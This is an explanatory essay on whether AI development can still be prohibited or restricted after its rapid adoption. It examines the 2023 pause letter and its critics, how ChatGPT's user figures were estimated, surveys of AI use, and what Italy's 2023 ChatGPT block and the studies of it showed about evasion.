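# Whether AI development can realistically be prohibited or restricted after its rapid adoption

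## The objection, its premises and the terms it uses

Proposals to prohibit or restrict the development of artificial intelligence (AI) range from licences and audits for the companies that build AI models to treaties that would forbid anyone to build stronger ones. A common objection is that all of them come too late. Hundreds of millions of people already use AI, businesses have built it into their products, and no government, on this view, can now stop it. The objection is about feasibility, so a person can hold it and regret it at once. The readers in Live Science's *'There's no shoving that genie back in the bottle'* are a case in point. Of 1,787 who answered an online poll, 46% wanted to stop AI development immediately and another 30% wanted to delay it until safeguards exist, yet most of those who left comments thought the moment had passed. (Readers chose for themselves whether to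 answer, so the percentages are no guide to the wider public.)

### The 2023 pause letter and the first replies

In the spring of 2023, the objection became a stock reply to the Future of Life Institute's open letter *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023). The institute is a think tank whose founders include the physicist Max Tegmark and the Skype cofounder Jaan Tallinn. The signatories asked all AI labs to pause, for at least six months, the training of any system more powerful than GPT-4, the language model that OpenAI had released that March. They wanted the pause to be public and outsiders to be able to verify that every major lab had stopped. If the labs could not arrange this quickly, the signatories called on governments to impose a moratorium.

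The AI researchers Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell signed the letter, as did Elon Musk, the Apple cofounder Steve Wozniak and the historian Yuval Noah Harari. Kahn (2023), in *Elon Musk and Apple cofounder Steve Wozniak among over 1,100 who sign*, reported more than 1,100 signatures at the launch. The Future of Life Institute had 27,565 by 5 May, and its *As Six-Month Pause Letter Expires, Experts Call for Regulation* (2023) reported more than 30,000 by September.

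Kahn also noted that the letter did not define the "power" of a model or explain how anyone would verify a pause. Two days later, the Future of Life Institute's *FAQs about FLI's Open Letter Calling for a Pause* (2023) addressed the first gap by suggesting a limit on the total computation that goes into a training run. It added that the pause would not affect systems already on the market and would bind only "a very small pool of actors" able to train models of that size.

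Critics responded within days, and several based their arguments on how widely people already used AI. Lance Ulanoff, in TechRadar's *Elon Musk wants to pause AI training*, wrote that the genie was out of the bottle. He argued that even if the labs paused training, people would go on using ChatGPT, Bing and Bard (the chatbots of OpenAI, Microsoft and Google), and that nobody should expect China or Russia to pause. Mark Sullivan, in Fast Company Middle East's *Is the letter calling for a pause on AI an impossible ask?*, also wrote that the genie was out of the bottle, because OpenAI was already letting developers embed GPT-4 in their apps and much of the research had spread through open-source models.

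Industry figures worried more about rivals. *‘It won’t solve the challenges’* (Pringle, 2023) reports that Bill Gates, the Microsoft cofounder, said he did not understand who could stop developing AI, or whether every country would agree to. Sundar Pichai, Google's chief executive, explained on a podcast why he could not simply email his engineers and tell them to pause. He asked what that would mean if others weren't doing the same, and said he saw no effective way to do it without governments (Mollman, 2023, *Google CEO won’t commit to pausing A.I. development*).

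Pichai doubted only a voluntary pause, and the signatories had named a government moratorium as the fallback. Andrew Ng, a computer scientist known for his work on deep learning, argued similarly in *Time to Push Back on AI Pessimism* that a pause was unworkable unless governments intervened, and that intervention would do even more damage to competition and innovation. His second claim is about whether governments should restrict AI, which is a separate dispute from whether they could.

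Some early critics objected to the letter on grounds other than futility. The linguist Emily Bender and the computer scientist Arvind Narayanan thought that it fed hype about AI and drew attention away from harms already occurring, Kahn reported. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a longtime writer on AI risk, declined to sign because he considered a six-month pause woefully insufficient, according to *On the FLI Open Letter*. Bengio answered the genie argument by granting that delay makes restriction harder but denying that it settles the matter. He asked Sullivan whether it was too late to do something about the climate, and said that people should have acted thirty years ago and that the longer they wait, the harder it gets.

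No general pause followed. Six months later, Axios' *The great AI "pause" that wasn't* (2023) described the work as "still charging ahead". Gizmodo's *Remember That Letter Calling for a Pause on AI* (2023) reported that Amazon had announced an investment of up to $4 billion in the AI developer Anthropic. Albergotti's *Author of ‘pause AI’ letter reflects on its impact* (2023) noted that companies and consumers had only sped up their adoption. However, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, told a US Senate hearing in May that the company had no plans to train GPT-5 within the next six months, according to The Decoder's *GPT-5 is "nowhere close," says OpenAI chief Sam Altman* (2023). If OpenAI kept to that, it stayed roughly within the letter's terms for a while without agreeing to them, but Google was building its Gemini model in the meantime.

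Governments responded mildly. The White House obtained voluntary safety commitments from AI companies, the European Union strengthened its draft AI law, and Britain called a summit on "frontier AI", meaning the most capable models of the day. Gary Marcus, a psychologist who had signed the letter, complained that no new laws had passed. A public request failed to stop competing companies, but no government put it into law, so the episode is fairly weak evidence about whether AI can be restricted.

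The institute made a stronger demand on 22 October 2025, as Semafor's *New petition calls for ban on AI “superintelligence”* (2025) reported. The Future of Life Institute's *Statement on Superintelligence* calls for a prohibition on developing superintelligence until there is broad scientific consensus that it can be done safely and controllably, and strong public buy-in. Hardin's *Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition* (2026) defines superintelligence as AI that can outperform all humans at most cognitive tasks. Bengio and Wozniak signed again, alongside the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton, Donald Trump's former aide Steve Bannon, Barack Obama's national security adviser Susan Rice and Prince Harry. One copy of the statement's website gives 71,390 signatures, while the institute's list of open letters gives 134,015.

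The 2025 demand sets conditions for lifting the ban but no end date. It is also further from anything people use, since nobody has yet built the system it would ban. Russell described it as a requirement for adequate safety measures rather than a ban "in the usual sense". The calls have continued in 2026, including a statement by more than 1,200 AI-company employees who want the US government to help build the tools for a slowdown (Nolan, 2026, *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*).

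### The argument in steps

The full objection has five premises. The critics of 2023 each used some of them, and none set out the whole chain.

1. People adopted AI faster than any earlier consumer product.
2. People evade bans on what they already use.
3. Users and investors will block restriction politically.
4. What governments cannot withdraw, they cannot keep from advancing.
5. If one company or country stops, others go on.

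Therefore restriction is unrealistic.

Ng came close to premise 1 when he said ChatGPT was reportedly the fastest-growing consumer application to date. Such claims rest partly on an estimate of 57 million users in its first full month. Ulanoff's prediction that no one would stop using chatbots resembles premise 2, although he was talking about habit and not about breaking a law. Premise 3 hardly appears in the early replies. Sullivan doubted that Congress could manage a moratorium, but his reason was that its members knew little about the technology and had struggled to pass even a broad privacy law. Gates, Pichai and Ulanoff all held premise 5.

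Premise 4 states literally what the genie image implies. Its more general form is technological determinism, the view that technologies arrive and spread largely regardless of what societies choose. The founders of the start-up Mechanize have defended this view in an essay.

### Use and development

"Stopping AI" can mean several different acts, and the premises do not all concern the same one.

Development is the research and training that produce a new or stronger model, such as OpenAI's work towards GPT-5. Deployment means making a finished model available to users, as OpenAI did when it opened GPT-4 to outside software developers. A company can develop a model and never deploy it, and a government can delay a release without restricting development. Anthony Aguirre, the Future of Life Institute's executive director, told Axios that China's approval process for chatbots and similar products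 proved that governments can slow releases if they want to. That process limits deployment but does not by itself prevent anyone from training a larger model.

AI uses computing in two ways, training and inference. In training, a computer adjusts a model's internal numbers, called parameters, using vast amounts of data until the model performs well. Researchers measure the size of a training run by its total number of arithmetic operations, or FLOP. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, by Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, cites an estimate of roughly 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP for the Chinese model DeepSeek-R1. Inference is running the trained model to answer a request, such as when someone asks ChatGPT to draft an email.

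A prohibition is a legal ban on an activity, and a restriction is any binding limit short of a ban. Scher and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute have drafted a treaty that contains both. It would prohibit training runs above 10²⁴ FLOP, restrict runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP by requiring approval and monitoring, and leave smaller runs unrestricted. Nobody could lawfully repeat the training of DeepSeek-R1. The drafters still intend people to keep their access to current AI applications, because the treaty would treat inference on existing models differently from training.

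The premises about fast adoption and evasion concern use, specifically how many people have the tools and what they would do if a government took the tools away. The premise that others continue when one stops is mainly about development. Political resistance concerns both, since users defend products they already have and investors have also put money into models that do not exist yet.

The objection needs premise 4 to move from the use of AI to its development. If the claims about adoption and evasion are entirely true, and no government could take ChatGPT away from the people who rely on it, then withdrawal is unrealistic. This does not show that governments cannot restrict the next training run, which only a few companies can carry out and whose product no user depends on yet. That conclusion requires the further premise that if a product cannot be recalled, the technology behind it cannot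 be controlled. Without premise 4, the case against limits on development has to rest on investors and rivals, and the number of users matters only to the extent that users defend future models as well as present ones.

Ulanoff's point that people would go on using chatbots during a pause was no objection to the letter, because the signatories had never asked anyone to stop using them. He concluded that systems in such wide use needed more training to get their facts right, which is a reason not to want a pause. People still often confuse limiting AI development with ending its use. 80,000 Hours' *Why Silicon Valley can’t slow down AI on its own* describes people who hear "slow down AI" and think it means shutting down ChatGPT. The article is right that developers could stop building anything more powerful and leave every present chatbot running, but whether anyone could enforce such a limit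 is a separate question.

Premise 4 has better support than a metaphor. Revenue from current users can help pay for future training. The same specialised chips can do both training and inference, so chips installed to run chatbots could be used for training instead. Outsiders can build on published models. Scher and colleagues also accept that better algorithms could make AI more capable even under a cap on the size of training runs, which is why they would restrict some research too. These considerations support a weaker premise, that wide use makes development harder to limit. How much harder is an empirical question, and added difficulty alone does not show that restriction is unrealistic.

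### Three senses of "realistic"

The word "realistic" covers three tests. A measure is enforceable if authorities could detect and stop most violations if it were law. It is politically attainable if a legislature or a group of states might adopt it. It is durable if it would last long enough, and bind enough developers, to change what gets built. A measure must pass all three tests to work, but evidence that it fails one doesn't show that it fails the others.

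The draft treaty by Scher and colleagues is, by their own account, enforceable but not attainable. They believe it would be technically sufficient to forestall superintelligence if states implemented it today, since frontier training takes thousands of expensive, specialised chips that inspectors could locate and monitor, but they write that the political will for it does not exist. Scher and colleagues want the treaty, however, and no state has tested whether it can be enforced. The White House commitments of 2023 were attainable, since companies agreed to them within months, but they were voluntary and so not enforceable. Aguirre dismissed them as "not nearly up to the task".

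The distinction matters because political will can change quickly, but a measure that inspectors could not check would stay unworkable however many governments wanted it. Scher and colleagues wrote their draft so that governments would have a text ready if political will did change.

Premise 5 matters mainly for durability. Mint's *Pressing pause on the race to develop frontier AI isn't impossible* describes the objection that a pause may be feasible in principle but has little hope of lasting while the United States and China each fear falling behind. Scher and colleagues roughly estimate that a pause by the United States alone might gain around six months before the nearest Chinese company caught up, and that an agreement between the two countries, without enforcement elsewhere, might hold for a couple of years before the next developer reached the same point.

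The Future of Life Institute defended the six-month pause proposed in 2023 by arguing that it was too short for other countries to catch up. Ng objected that it was too short to have much useful impact on a process lasting decades. If both were right, a pause short enough to keep a country from losing much ground to its rivals would also achieve little, and a longer one would need the rivals to join.

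## What ChatGPT's early user figures measure

The claim that people adopted AI faster than any earlier consumer product goes back to a research note that the investment bank UBS published on 1 February 2023, two months after OpenAI released ChatGPT. UBS analysts based their estimates partly on web-traffic data from the analytics firm Similarweb. OpenAI had not confirmed the estimates when the press reported them, according to Neowin (2023).

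### Where 57 million and 100 million come from

UBS estimated that ChatGPT had 57 million monthly active users in December 2022, its first full month. Engadget's *ChatGPT reportedly reached 100 million users in January* and ITIF, a technology-policy think tank, both attribute this figure to the bank. Press reports on the same UBS note give two different figures for January 2023. Inquirer Business' *ChatGPT sets record for fastest-growing user base* (2023), a reprint of a Reuters story, gives 100 million, and Wodecki (2023), in *ChatGPT May Be Fastest Growing App of All Time, UBS Says*, gives 123 million.

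The figures of 100 million and 123 million are compatible. Wodecki also quotes growth of 116% on the month before, which would take 57 million users to 123 million. Growth to exactly 100 million would be only 75%. So 123 million was probably the analysts' estimate for January, and 100 million was a milestone that estimate had passed.

Similarweb's figures measure website traffic, though most people quote them as numbers of users. A visit is one session on a website. A unique visitor is, roughly, a browser or device, counted once per period however often it returns. Similarweb estimated that ChatGPT's site had 28 million visits from 15.7 million unique visitors on 31 January 2023, or almost two visits each. Similarweb's *ChatGPT Tops 25 Million Daily Visits* (2023) mixes up the two terms, giving 25 million daily visits in the headline and 25 million daily "visitors" in the text.

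Visitor counts also differ from account counts. ChatGPT required an account until April 2024, so someone who opened the page in January 2023 and left after seeing a sign-up form or an overload notice would have been a visitor without ever using the chatbot. A person with a phone and a laptop might also count as two visitors, and a family sharing one computer as one. OpenAI's own counts have a milder version of this problem. In *How People Use ChatGPT*, Chatterji, Cunningham and colleagues (2025) expect the company's total to exceed the number of people somewhat, since one person may hold two accounts, and a logged-out user who clears cookies or changes device looks like a new one.

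Similarweb warns that its data include "estimations and extrapolations", and the press reports of the UBS note give no margin of error. The safest reading of the 57 million figure is tens of millions.

### How many people, and how often

The world had about eight billion people at the end of 2022. If each of the 57 million was a separate person, about 0.7% of humanity used ChatGPT that December. On the higher January estimate, the share was about 1.5%. That is remarkable for a two-month-old product, but more than 98% of people had not used it when the first commentators declared AI unstoppable.

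The daily figures give some idea of how often people came back. UBS reported an average of about 13 million unique visitors a day in January, or 10.6% of the month's 123 million. The average visitor therefore came on about 3.3 of the month's 31 days.

An average can hide a core of devoted users, but the same numbers limit how large that core could have been. Everyone in the monthly count came at least once, which uses up 123 million of the 403 million visitor-days and leaves 280 million for return visits. A person who came on ten days or more used at least nine of those. At most 31 million people can have done so, and the other three quarters or more came on fewer than ten days. By the same reasoning, no more than about 9 million people can have visited every day. (With 100 million as the monthly figure, the share who came on fewer than ten days is still at least two thirds.)

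This somewhat understates people's interest, because ChatGPT was growing so fast that many of January's visitors first arrived late in the month and had few days left to return. But UBS analyst Lloyd Walmsley was cautious, saying that the next question was ChatGPT's staying power and that there might be "an element of people just coming to look", Engadget reported.

### The race to 100 million

The record in the headlines came from comparing how long each service took to reach 100 million users: two months for ChatGPT, nine months for TikTok after its global launch, and two and a half years for Instagram. The TikTok and Instagram figures came from Sensor Tower, a different analytics firm from the one that supplied the ChatGPT figure.

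The comparison favors ChatGPT for several reasons. ChatGPT was a free web page that anyone with a browser could open, while TikTok and Instagram users had to install an app, and Instagram at first ran only on the iPhone. Far more people were online in 2022 than in 2010, when Instagram started. Unlike a social network, a chatbot is useful even if none of the user's friends have joined. ChatGPT also received unusually wide publicity. Synthedia's *OpenAI Rides ChatGPT Momentum to 667M Website Visits* (2023) noted references to it in television advertisements and a talk-show monologue.

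The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, who argue that AI will spread much as earlier general-purpose technologies did, make several of these points in *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*. They call the popular chart of the race to 100 million users perhaps the most misleading "rapid adoption" meme of all, and note that the 2016 mobile game Pokémon Go and Meta's social network Threads, launched in July 2023, initially grew as fast as ChatGPT or faster. Epoch AI's *After the ChatGPT Moment*, which argues on the whole that AI has spread unusually fast, names the same two exceptions but points out that Pokémon Go's milestone was 100 million downloads, not monthly users.

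Threads had a head start because Meta built it on Instagram's existing user base. Narayanan and Kapoor say it turned out to be "something of a dud" after its launch, though they give no retention figures. If they are right, a product can reach 100 million people in record time without many of them coming to rely on it. Pokémon Go is older than ChatGPT, so the phrase "faster than any earlier consumer product" in premise 1 may be false, but "faster than almost any" is safe.

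### The figures since 2023

OpenAI has since published its own counts of weekly users, a stricter measure than UBS's monthly one. *OpenAI 称 ChatGPT AI 周活用户超 12 亿，付费用户超过 1 亿* (2026), an article on the Chinese technology news site IT之家, lists the company's announcements. The table shows some of them after the UBS estimates.

| Period | Users | Measure |
|---|---|---|
| December 2022 | 57 million | monthly, UBS estimate |
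| January 2023 | 100 or 123 million | monthly, UBS estimate |
| November 2023 | 100 million | weekly, OpenAI |
| August 2024 | 200 million | weekly, OpenAI |
| December 2024 | 300 million | weekly, OpenAI |
| July 2025 | about 700 million | weekly, OpenAI |
| October 2025 | 800 million | weekly, OpenAI |
| February 2026 | over 900 million | weekly, OpenAI |
| August 2026 | over 1 billion | weekly, OpenAI |
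| September–October 2026 | 1.2 billion | weekly, OpenAI |

ChatGPT's growth clearly slowed between January and November 2023, but the figures are hard to compare. The January figure is 100 million monthly users and the November figure is 100 million weekly users, which implies a larger monthly total. Narayanan and Kapoor take the slowdown as a sign that the people curious about ChatGPT had already tried it in the early rush. However, the later rise was already under way when they wrote, and the weekly count has grown twelvefold in the three years since November 2023.

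Growth has not been steady. Herald Business' *OpenAI reaches 1 billion users* (2026) reports that OpenAI missed its target of a billion users by the end of 2025 and attributes this to competition from Google and Anthropic. The company announced "1 billion active users" at the end of July 2026, but that total included people who reached its models through other companies' products, according to Asianet Newsable's *ChatGPT Tops 1B Weekly Users As OpenAI Rolls Out GPT-5.6*. ChatGPT itself reached a billion weekly users in August. On 2 November, Adam Fry, who runs OpenAI's consumer products, put the figure at 1.2 billion, as IT之家's *OpenAI ChatGPT最新数据* (2026) reported, a gain of 200 million in about two months. OpenAI had lifted the limit on free text messages in August, which may have helped.

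Fortune (2026) cites an outside estimate of 810 million monthly ChatGPT users in late 2025, when OpenAI claimed 800 million weekly users. Both figures could be right only if almost everyone who used ChatGPT in a given month also used it every week, which is unlikely. More likely, either the outside estimate was too low or OpenAI's count included many duplicates.

Even with a generous allowance for duplicates, 1.2 billion is about one person in seven. ChatGPT is no longer the only chatbot of this size. Google claimed a billion monthly users for its Gemini app in August 2026, and Meta had claimed more than a billion for its assistant the previous autumn. TVN24's *Globalny fenomen. Ponad miliard każdego tygodnia* warns against comparing these monthly figures with OpenAI's weekly ones. Adding the three figures together would also overstate the total number of users, since many people use more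 than one chatbot.

There is less data on businesses. Epoch AI used card-spending data from Ramp, a corporate credit card issuer, to estimate that nearly 40% of American businesses were paying for AI products by mid-2025. The analysts reweighted the data to resemble the wider economy but were still cautious about the estimate, because Ramp's customers may be early adopters of technology generally. The estimate also counts a firm with a single subscription the same as one that runs its whole customer service on AI.

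### How much people use it

User counts show how widely AI has spread, but not how much people use it. The economists Alexander Bick, Adam Blandin and David Deming have tried to measure both since August 2024 with a nationally representative survey of Americans aged 18 to 64. In the first round, nearly 40% of respondents had used generative AI, the kind that produces text or images. The internet had reached 20% two years after its mass-market launch, and the personal computer 20% after three years, according to Harvard Gazette (2024).

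The survey is better evidence for premise 1 than how quickly ChatGPT reached 100 million users, because it samples people and compares shares of a population. But a personal computer was expensive in 1984, and the internet required a computer and a connection, as The Decoder noted, whereas ChatGPT was free to people who already had both. Cheap access is part of why AI spread fast, so the comparison is a valid measure of speed, but it is a poor guide to how much people value the technology, since computer buyers had to pay for theirs.

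Use was modest in late 2024. *The Rapid Adoption of Generative AI*, by Bick, Blandin and Deming, reports that 45% of adults in this age group used generative AI, but only 10% of workers used it every workday, and another 17% used it on some days of the previous week. Workers used it for between 1% and 7% of all work hours, and respondents reported time savings equal to 1.4% of all hours worked.

Those numbers have risen since. *The State of Generative AI Adoption in 2025* (Bick, Blandin and Deming, 2025) puts the share of adults using generative AI at 54.6%. By the second quarter of 2026, nearly four in ten workers had used it for work in the past week, according to the writer Dror Poleg's summary of the survey. Reported time savings rose from 1.62% of work hours in early 2025 to 2.16% in early 2026, according to FRED's *Generative Artificial Intelligence, Time Savings*. In a forty-hour week,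 that is a rise from about 39 minutes to 52, averaged over all workers. Workers estimate these savings themselves, and people are not especially good at judging how long a task would have taken without help.

Chatterji and colleagues instead used OpenAI's own records. All seven authors except Deming worked at OpenAI. The team drew a random sample of about 1.1 million conversations from consumer accounts between May 2024 and June 2025, took one message from each, and had a language model classify it so that no researcher read what users had written. They excluded business accounts, users under 18, people who were not logged in, and anyone who had opted out of sharing messages for training.

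They found that daily messages had grown from 451 million to 2.6 billion in the year to June 2025, nearly a sixfold increase. Work-related messages more than tripled, but other messages grew eightfold, so the share related to work fell from 47% to 27%. People mostly wanted practical guidance, information or help with writing. In July 2025 the average weekly user sent somewhat under four messages a day. (The work share may have recovered since: *How People Use ChatGPT in Australia* (2026) cites a global figure of 37.3% from OpenAI's more recent data, though the two measures may differ.)

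The study also helps with Walmsley's question about people who had just come to look. Chatterji and colleagues grouped users by when they signed up and followed each group's messages over time. The earliest group sent somewhat fewer messages during 2023, more from late 2024, and more than ever by mid-2025. Messages per active user also rose in every group, but that could happen simply because light users left. Their leaving could not raise the earliest group's total. That total still does not show how many of the original users remained, since half as many people each sending three times as many messages would also raise it.

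OpenAI's *How ChatGPT adoption has expanded* (2026) reports that six months after signing up, users send 50% more messages a day than they did at the start and have tried twice as many kinds of task. The second figure cannot fall, because OpenAI counts every kind of task a user has ever tried. The company also excluded anyone who sent no messages in the first 28 days, the people most likely to have signed up out of curiosity.

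A rough check on the January 2023 calculation supports the same conclusion as these studies. Epoch AI cites 160 million daily users for March 2025, when OpenAI claimed 500 million weekly users. If daily users were still only 10.6% of monthly users, as in January 2023, ChatGPT would have had about 1.5 billion monthly users, three times its weekly count. That is hard to believe, so the typical user was almost certainly returning more often than two years earlier.

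### Trying a tool and reorganising work around it

Narayanan and Kapoor's main objection to the "rapid adoption" story would hold even if every user count were exact. They distinguish deployment, which may take a company a single day, from diffusion, in which people and organisations change what they do. In their account, individuals have to learn what a tool is good for and adapt their habits, and then organisations have to change their structures and procedures, sometimes after legislators have changed the law. Organisational change is usually slower because it requires many people to act together. Their example is air traffic control, which still runs on mid-twentieth-century technology although everyone can see the drawbacks of the delay.

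Adoption can be measured by how many people use a capability, how long they use it and what they use it for. Almost a year after OpenAI released its "thinking" models, which work through a problem at length before answering, fewer than 1% of users used them on a given day. A majority of American doctors told the American Medical Association that they used AI, but this included transcribing dictated notes. About 12% asked a chatbot for a second opinion on a diagnosis in 2024, up from 11% the year before.

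Narayanan and Kapoor report that use of the thinking models rose dramatically once GPT-5 began choosing the model automatically, so the earlier figure of 1% reflected how few people bothered to choose a model from the menu as much as any lack of demand. Epoch AI estimates that the amount of text OpenAI's systems processed per user may have grown up to twentyfold between late 2023 and late 2024, though longer answers account for some of that growth and the estimate rests on a single remark by Sam Altman. Paying customers were a shrinking share of ChatGPT's users when Epoch AI wrote, about 4% in April 2025, but by December 2026 OpenAI had over 100 million of them, including business seats, or roughly 8% of its weekly users.

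These figures don't measure how far employers have reorganised work around AI, and the best recent evidence suggests that they haven't done much of it. In *What Work Does Generative AI Do?*, Bick, Blandin and colleagues (2026) asked American workers which of their tasks they used AI for. In 80% of occupations, and for 40% of tasks, at least one worker in five used it. In most of these cases, however, fewer than half of the workers did, and some people used it for many more tasks than others who did similar work. If employers had rebuilt jobs around AI, colleagues in the same job would probably use it in similar ways. The variation looks more like individuals deciding for themselves. An employer whose staff use AI by choice can probably manage without it more easily than one that has redesigned the work.

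Narayanan and Kapoor agree with AI's enthusiasts that it "is not going away". But they explicitly reject technological determinism, and they infer from AI's slow diffusion that governments and institutions have time to shape how people use it. They would direct that effort at deployment and worry less about how fast developers build stronger models, so their argument offers little direct support for limiting training.

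### What premise 1 establishes

Premise 1 is true if "any" is changed to "almost any", and the survey comparison with the computer and the internet supports it better than the UBS note does. But fast adoption alone does not support the objection, because how hard a technology is to withdraw depends on how much people and firms rely on it. In early 2023 there was little sign that they relied on ChatGPT. A government that blocked it that January would have taken away a service the average visitor opened on about three days in the month. By late 2026, a block would have affected over a billion people a week, many of whom used ChatGPT at work, although few employers had reorganised around it. The critics who called AI unstoppable in the spring of 2023 were right about where adoption was heading, but the dependence they described mostly came later, during years in which governments could have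 acted and chose not to.

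## What happened when governments blocked ChatGPT and other mass-market services

In the spring of 2023, OpenAI closed ChatGPT to people in Italy for four weeks because a regulator had objected to it, and several teams of researchers have studied what users did during the block. Premise 2 of the objection to restricting AI, that people evade bans on what they already use, predicts that the block would fail. Some Italians certainly evaded it. It is harder to establish how many did and whether it mattered, since a regulator can get what it wants from a company even if some people keep using the company's service.

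### Italy's order and what came of it

On 30 March 2023, Italy's data protection authority, the Garante, issued an urgent order that temporarily barred OpenAI from processing the personal data of people in Italy. According to Tribunale di Roma (2026), the court that later reviewed the case, the Garante acted after press reports of a data breach at ChatGPT ten days earlier. It also objected that OpenAI had no legal basis for collecting personal data in bulk to train its models. The European Audiovisual Observatory notes that OpenAI then blocked Italian users itself and promised to cooperate. The order applied only to OpenAI, so Italians who still reached ChatGPT were not violating it.

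A second order, dated 11 April, set out how OpenAI could restore the service. The Garante published the terms in a notice, *ChatGPT* (2023), with a deadline of 30 April. Among other things, OpenAI had to keep out children under 13 and older minors who lacked their parents' consent. It also had to run a campaign by 15 May on radio and television, in newspapers and online, telling people how it used their data for training.

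ChatGPT returned to Italy on 28 April. By then, OpenAI had published a page explaining to users and non-users which personal data it trained on, according to the law firm Lewis Silkin (2023). IAPP's *Garante permits reactivation of ChatGPT in Italy* reports that OpenAI had also introduced a form that people in the EU could use to opt out of having their data used for training. None of these changes required OpenAI to retrain or withdraw a model, even though the authority's complaint was partly about training. The order restricted deployment in one country but did not restrict development.

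The dispute over penalties lasted far longer than the suspension. In November 2024 the Garante fined OpenAI €15 million in its *Provvedimento 2 novembre 2024 n. 755* (2024) and ordered it to run a new six-month information campaign. It held that OpenAI had failed to report the breach, had started training on personal data without first identifying a legal basis, had no system for checking ages and had not run the earlier information campaign as ordered. The Rome court suspended the fine in March 2025, provided that OpenAI guaranteed the full sum, and annulled the whole decision on 18 March 2026.

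The judge found that the Garante, Italy's data protection authority, should have sent the OpenAI case to Dublin, and did not examine whether OpenAI had broken the rules. Under the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), a company with a single European base answers mainly to the authority of the country where that base is. The Irish authority had recognised OpenAI's Irish subsidiary as that base in February 2024, while the Italian case was still open. Cross-Border Data Forum's *Generative AI and GDPR Enforcement in Europe* (2026), written the day after the ruling, goes further than the judge's reasons when it claims that the ruling overturned the substance of the Garante's decision.

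The annulment did not affect the 2023 order that had led OpenAI to close the service. The judge noted that the GDPR still lets a national authority take provisional measures when it sees an urgent need, so another country could presumably issue a similar order. The closure led OpenAI to make the changes Italy wanted in a month, but after three years Italy had collected no penalty.

### What Italian programmers did

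Programmers leave a public record of their work on GitHub, a site for storing and sharing code, so researchers could compare Italians with people in nearby countries who still had ChatGPT. In *The Unintended Consequences of Censoring Digital Technology*, Kreitmeir and Raschky (2023) followed 8,193 GitHub users, 1,786 in Italy and the rest in Austria and France. They used a method called difference-in-differences, subtracting the change in Austria and France after the block from the change in Italy over the same days. They reported that Italian developers' output fell by around 50% in the first two business days and then recovered.

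For that figure, Kreitmeir and Raschky counted releases, meaning packaged versions of a program that other people can download and install, not the amount of code Italian programmers wrote. Developers rarely publish releases. The chance of one on any given day was about 2.4%, and the block lowered it by about 1.2 percentage points, or half. The drop appeared only among developers who listed a company or other organisation on their profile. Those who listed none showed no significant change on any measure, and broader counts of activity and code contributions did not change significantly in either group.

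Kreitmeir and Raschky also looked for signs that people were evading the block. On its first working day, searches in Italy for circumvention tools rose by 52 points on Google's 100-point scale of search popularity. Over the whole week, they averaged about 21 points above the expected level. Use of one such tool rose by about 9%, while use of another barely changed. Kreitmeir and Raschky concluded that developers lost two days looking for a way around the block before finding one.

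The timing is consistent with output recovering because developers evaded the block, but the evidence is indirect. The search data cover the whole country and the output data cover a small group of developers, and Kreitmeir and Raschky could not check whether the developers whose output recovered were the ones who had evaded the block. The search data also don't show what share of ChatGPT's Italian users regained access, because they count people who searched and gave up the same as people who succeeded.

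A year later the same economists replaced this paper with a larger one, *The Heterogeneous Productivity Effects of Generative AI* (Kreitmeir and Raschky, 2024). It covered over 36,000 developers, added Spain to the comparison and looked mainly at whether a developer had produced anything on a given day. They found no significant overall effect on output over the first four working days, although Italian developers marked about a third fewer issues (bug reports and requests) as resolved. Less experienced developers, who had joined GitHub in 2017 or later, were about 10% more likely to produce something in the first two business days. Kreitmeir and Raschky suspect that ChatGPT had been giving these developers faulty code whose errors they couldn't recognise.

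*Beyond Code* (Bonabi, Bana and colleagues, 2025) found a different result among 88,022 developers in Italy, France and Portugal. The study compared Ital ​ians with similar developers abroad for eight weeks before the block, four during it and four after. Productivity, measured by new projects and code contributions, fell by 6.4% during the block. It fell by 15.2% among the newest quarter of developers, who had not fully recovered four weeks after ChatGPT came back, while more experienced developers showed no significant loss.

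Three papers on the same event report a 50% fall, no overall change and a 6.4% fall. Much of the gap comes from what each team counted. The 50% fall was in releases, which are rare and easy to postpone, so a small disturbance can halve them for two days. The 2024 paper mostly records whether a developer did anything on a given day, whereas Bonabi and colleagues counted how much each developer did in a week. A developer who worked every day but finished less would show up only in the weekly count. This difference can't fully explain the gap, though, because Kreitmeir and Raschky report broadly similar results when they count actions instead.

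Bonabi and colleagues attribute the different results to the earlier study's short window, since software takes longer than four days to write. But they got much the same result when they reran their own analysis on the first week alone, so the short window cannot be the full explanation. The two teams also used different cutoffs to separate beginners from others, half the sample and a quarter, but that hardly explains why one found a gain and the other a loss. Whether the block helped or hurt beginners remains unsettled. The larger and longer study probably deserves more weight on the overall effect.

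If its estimate is right, it counts against premise 2. People who evade a block keep using the tool, so if nearly every Italian developer had regained access within days, the measured effect over four weeks would have been small. The estimated weekly falls are about 8%, 3%, 1% and 7%, and only the first is statistically clear. They don't show evasion spreading steadily until the block stopped having an effect, but they are too noisy to rule that out.

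The teams also disagree about what else Italians could have used. Kreitmeir and Raschky wrote in 2024 that the rival chatbots Claude and Bard were still accessible. Bonabi and colleagues contradict this with release dates, which are the better evidence. They report that Bard reached the EU in July 2023 and Claude reached Europe in May 2024. GitHub's paid coding assistant stayed available, but Bonabi and colleagues found similar losses in programming languages it covered and in those it did not, which suggests that few people switched to it.

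### What posts on X can and cannot show

The claim that Italy's ban failed rests partly on public reaction. In *Unpopular Policies, Ineffective Bans*, Bolici, Varone and Diana (2024) used a language model to classify the tone of 15,005 Italian posts on X from the week before the block to the week after it. Negative posts made up 34% of the total before the block, 61% during it and 36% afterwards. The daily number of posts rose from 92 to 462 during the block, then fell to 203.

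The posts show that people on X noticed the ban and that many disliked it, but they are weaker evidence of public opinion in Italy. Bolici and colleagues kept only posts that mentioned ChatGPT together with at least one of ten search terms, including the Italian for "block" and "privacy", so their sample was bound to include arguments about the ban. More than half of the posts were duplicates such as reposts. Negative posts might also have been criticizing OpenAI, whose handling of data was the reason for the order, rather than the ban itself.

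When two of the researchers read a random sample of 750 distinct posts, they found only 152 that argued for or against the ban, with 100 opposing it and 52 supporting it. Opponents mostly called the ban undemocratic, feared that Italy would fall behind, or thought they had lost control of their data long ago. The ban was unpopular in these posts, but opinion was much more evenly divided than the paper's title suggests.

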